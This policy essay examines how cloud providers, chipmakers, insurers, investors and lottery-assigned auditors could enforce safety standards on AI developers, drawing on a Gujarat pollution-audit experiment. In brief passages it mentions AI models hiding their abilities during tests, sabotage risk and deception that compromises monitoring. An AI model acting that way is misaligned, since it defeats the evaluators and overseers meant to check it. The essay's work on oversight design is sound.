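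The nuclear insurers also lose unusually little money by enforcing their standards. If ANI refused to insure a site, the site couldn't legally run, and ANI would lose only about $1.5 million a year in premiums. Google earns nothing from the certificate authorities it removes. By contrast, rough estimates suggest that cutting Anthropic off under the SpaceX lease might cost Anthropic $13 billion and SpaceX $9 billion.

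A supplier that a developer badly needs usually earns a lot from that developer, so the most powerful enforcers tend to be reluctant to act. A chip shortage weakens this tendency.

### Nvidia on China and on safety

Nvidia has the same leverage over a foreign neocloud whether it asks about Chinese customers or safety tests, but it is only known to ask about Chinese customers. The US government has written rules about China and punishes suppliers that break them, while safety testing has no equivalent rules or penalties. Their absence probably explains more of Nvidia's inaction on safety than any lack of leverage.

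### Who hires the inspector

Enforcers often rely on inspectors chosen and paid by the company being inspected. Certificate authorities, for example, choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on how much this matters. It reports a two-year experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the state's pollution regulator.

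Gujarat had required yearly audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. An audit firm couldn't keep the same client for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid about $480 for an audit that cost roughly $800 to do properly, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but when independent engineers measured the same pollutant, 59% of the readings were over the limit.

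The researchers took 473 plants and changed the system for a random half of them:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings again, without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

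Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%. The improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest firms. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Part of this is due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Pollution would probably have fallen much less if nobody had been ready to act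 on honest reports.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't tell which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they didn't randomise its timing.

### Referees for AI developers

Several US politicians want governments to license private inspectors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check AI developers' safety work. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire an IVO. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court. A California bill to shield certified developers from liability failed.

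In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) objects that developers would shop for the most lenient IVO, much as issuers of securities shopped for good credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Supporters reply that the government could revoke a lenient IVO's licence. Weil argues that a government with enough expertise to do that would have much less need for IVOs. Weil would instead make liability insurance mandatory and let insurers do the checking, since they would lose money if they missed a problem.

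The Gujarat results support Weil's account of the problem but suggest a simpler fix. The new system there still used private auditors but changed who chose them, paid them and checked their work. A public body could do the same for AI by charging each developer a fee, assigning an IVO by lottery and paying a different one to repeat some of the tests. The public body would need some expertise, but less than if it designed and ran every test itself.

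Repeating a few tests can catch a lot of cheating. If an IVO reports ten results and another IVO repeats two of the tests at random, the chance of catching a single faked result is 20%, and the chance of catching at least one of five is 78%.

A lottery also has an advantage over insurance for the worst risks. Weil concedes that premiums wouldn't reflect extreme catastrophes, so Weil's proposal would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. An IVO that earns a bonus for accuracy has the same incentive whether it's testing for small errors or for help with biological weapons.

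AI models are harder to test than chimney smoke, though. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from a chimney, but the result of an AI test can depend on how skilfully the tester questions the model. There are also few AI inspectors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that specialist safety evaluators employed only a few hundred people worldwide.

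### The standards developers have set themselves

An honest inspector still needs a rule to check against. The obvious source is a developer's own safety framework, the document in which it explains how it will handle dangerous capabilities. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

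| Framework | Score |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 34% |
| **OpenAI** | 33% |
| **Google DeepMind** | 20% |
| **Microsoft** | 18% |
| **Amazon** | 18% |
| **xAI** | 16% |
| **Nvidia** | 16% |
| **Median of all twelve** | 18% |
| **Best existing answer on every criterion** | 54% |

The scores measure what companies have promised, not what they do, and they are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42.

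Even so, the wording of these documents makes them hard to enforce. Developers often write that they "may" do something, and a cloud provider can't fairly cut off a customer for not doing what it only said it might do. None of the twelve frameworks sets a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model. Google DeepMind has made some of its thresholds vaguer. An earlier version of its framework gave doubling the pace of AI research as an example of too much acceleration by AI, but a later version drops the number.

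Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also allowed the companies to consider competitors' weaker safeguards. This is understandable for a company acting alone, but a supplier that enforced such a clause would be excusing one developer's carelessness because of another's. The supplier would need to write a common minimum and apply it to every developer.

The likely enforcers have some of the weaker frameworks. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) all supply AI developers, and their frameworks all scored well below those of Anthropic and OpenAI. A supplier that demanded precise promises from its customers would come under pressure to make some itself.

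A few existing promises are precise enough to enforce. Naver, a South Korean company, says it will evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. An auditor could check that from dated test records.

### What an outsider could check

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of audit, with rough costs:

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor could find | What it could miss |
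|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Obvious dangerous abilities in one system | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice |
| **2** | Several months, $1 million or more | Skipped or selectively reported tests in the areas it samples | Hidden training runs and determined fraud |
| **3** | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
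| **4** | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new ways to cheat |

The proposal recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced. In January 2026 only a few level 1 audits existed, including METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The proposal projected that level 2 would be ready by mid-2026 and that levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. Many of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, so they stand to gain if auditing spreads, but they are fairly frank about its limits.

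Outsiders can check some practices without special access. Anyone can see whether a developer published test results with a new model. Stelling and colleagues report, for example, that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its testing) after promising to share such results. Researchers can also test whether a public model refuses dangerous requests, though the developer might suspend their accounts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends legal protection for outside evaluators for reasons like this.

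An auditor with access to staff and records could check whether the developer finished an agreed list of tests before release, whether it released the model it tested, and who approved the release. Security firms already know how to inspect ordinary protections against hackers, but they have less experience with threats specific to AI.

Outsiders can't yet rule out a secret training run or a dangerous model that the developer uses only internally. They also can't be sure that a model isn't hiding its abilities during a test. They can't say whether the total risk is acceptable either, partly because none of the twelve frameworks states what probability of disaster the company would consider too high.

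An enforceable safety condition today would therefore mostly cover procedure, such as finishing the tests, letting an auditor repeat some of them and reporting accidents promptly. A developer could meet it and still release something dangerous. The developer could also limit what the public learns, since none of the twelve frameworks guarantees outside evaluators the right to publish without interference. A supplier's contract would need to include that right.

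The price of an audit is not a serious obstacle. At the full rate of its SpaceX lease, Anthropic would pay $1 million in rent about every 14 minutes. Delaying a release to fix what the auditor found could cost far more than the audit itself.

### Leverage, visibility and willingness

No AI supplier, insurer or investor does well on all three. This ranking is a judgement about late 2026, with 1 the strongest:

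| Third party | Leverage | Visibility | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cloud providers** | 1: they can stop work quickly | 2: they see how much computing a customer uses | 2: they sometimes act after a scandal |
| **Chipmakers** | 2: almost everyone needs them, but a cut-off takes months to hurt | 4: they mainly see who has the chips | 3: they act mostly on government rules |
| **Investors** | 3: strong before a big funding round, weak afterwards | 3: they see accounts and sometimes board papers | 4: most want fast growth |
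| **Insurers** | 4: developers can manage without them | 1: they can demand tests before selling cover | 1: they pay some of the claims |

Chipmakers would rank first for leverage if they all acted together, since TSMC makes even the chips that Google designs for itself. Ranking insurers first for visibility is generous, because they know how to inspect a client but frontier developers have little reason to let them. Still, the third party with the most reason to enforce standards has the least leverage.

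### Combinations that cover the gaps

The most promising combination is an independent auditor and a cloud provider, linked by a lease clause like the one sketched for SpaceX. The auditor finds violations the provider can't see, and a failed audit triggers a penalty imposed by the provider. No compute contract is publicly known to contain such a clause.

Better detection would allow much milder penalties. With the 20% chance of a cut-off in the earlier examples, the penalty must cost a developer more than $2.5 billion to deter it from cutting corners to save $500 million. If an auditor catches 80% of violations and the contract makes the provider act 90% of the time, the chance rises to 72%, and a penalty of about $700 million is enough. A ban on new training runs for a few weeks might cost that much, and the provider could keep collecting rent in the meantime.

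Neither the AI developer nor the compute provider should choose the auditor. The developer would prefer a lenient one, while a provider with its own AI models might prefer one that was hard on its rivals. Choosing an accredited auditor by lottery, and having a second auditor repeat some of the tests, would deal with both problems.

A cloud provider could also give an insurer more leverage by making insurance a condition of its leases. If a lease required $1 billion of liability cover from an insurer that inspects its clients, a customer that lost its cover could also lose its computing power, much as a nuclear operator that left INPO would lose the insurance it needs. The lease should separately require tests for catastrophic risks, because losses from a catastrophe would exceed the policy limit. Insurers willing to sell $1 billion of cover might also be hard to find.

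Chipmakers could help stop developers from moving to a more lenient provider. Nvidia could require every cloud company that buys its chips to put the same audit clause in its leases. This would carry less antitrust risk than an agreement among the cloud companies. The clause wouldn't cover developers that use Google's chips in Google's data centres.

Investors could pay for the inspections. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists insurers, regulators and industry-wide levies among the possible alternatives to developers paying their own auditors, but doesn't recommend one. A levy of 0.01% on new share sales would be simple to collect. It would have brought in about $12 million from the $118 billion that Anthropic raised in November, roughly enough for a dozen level 2 audits.
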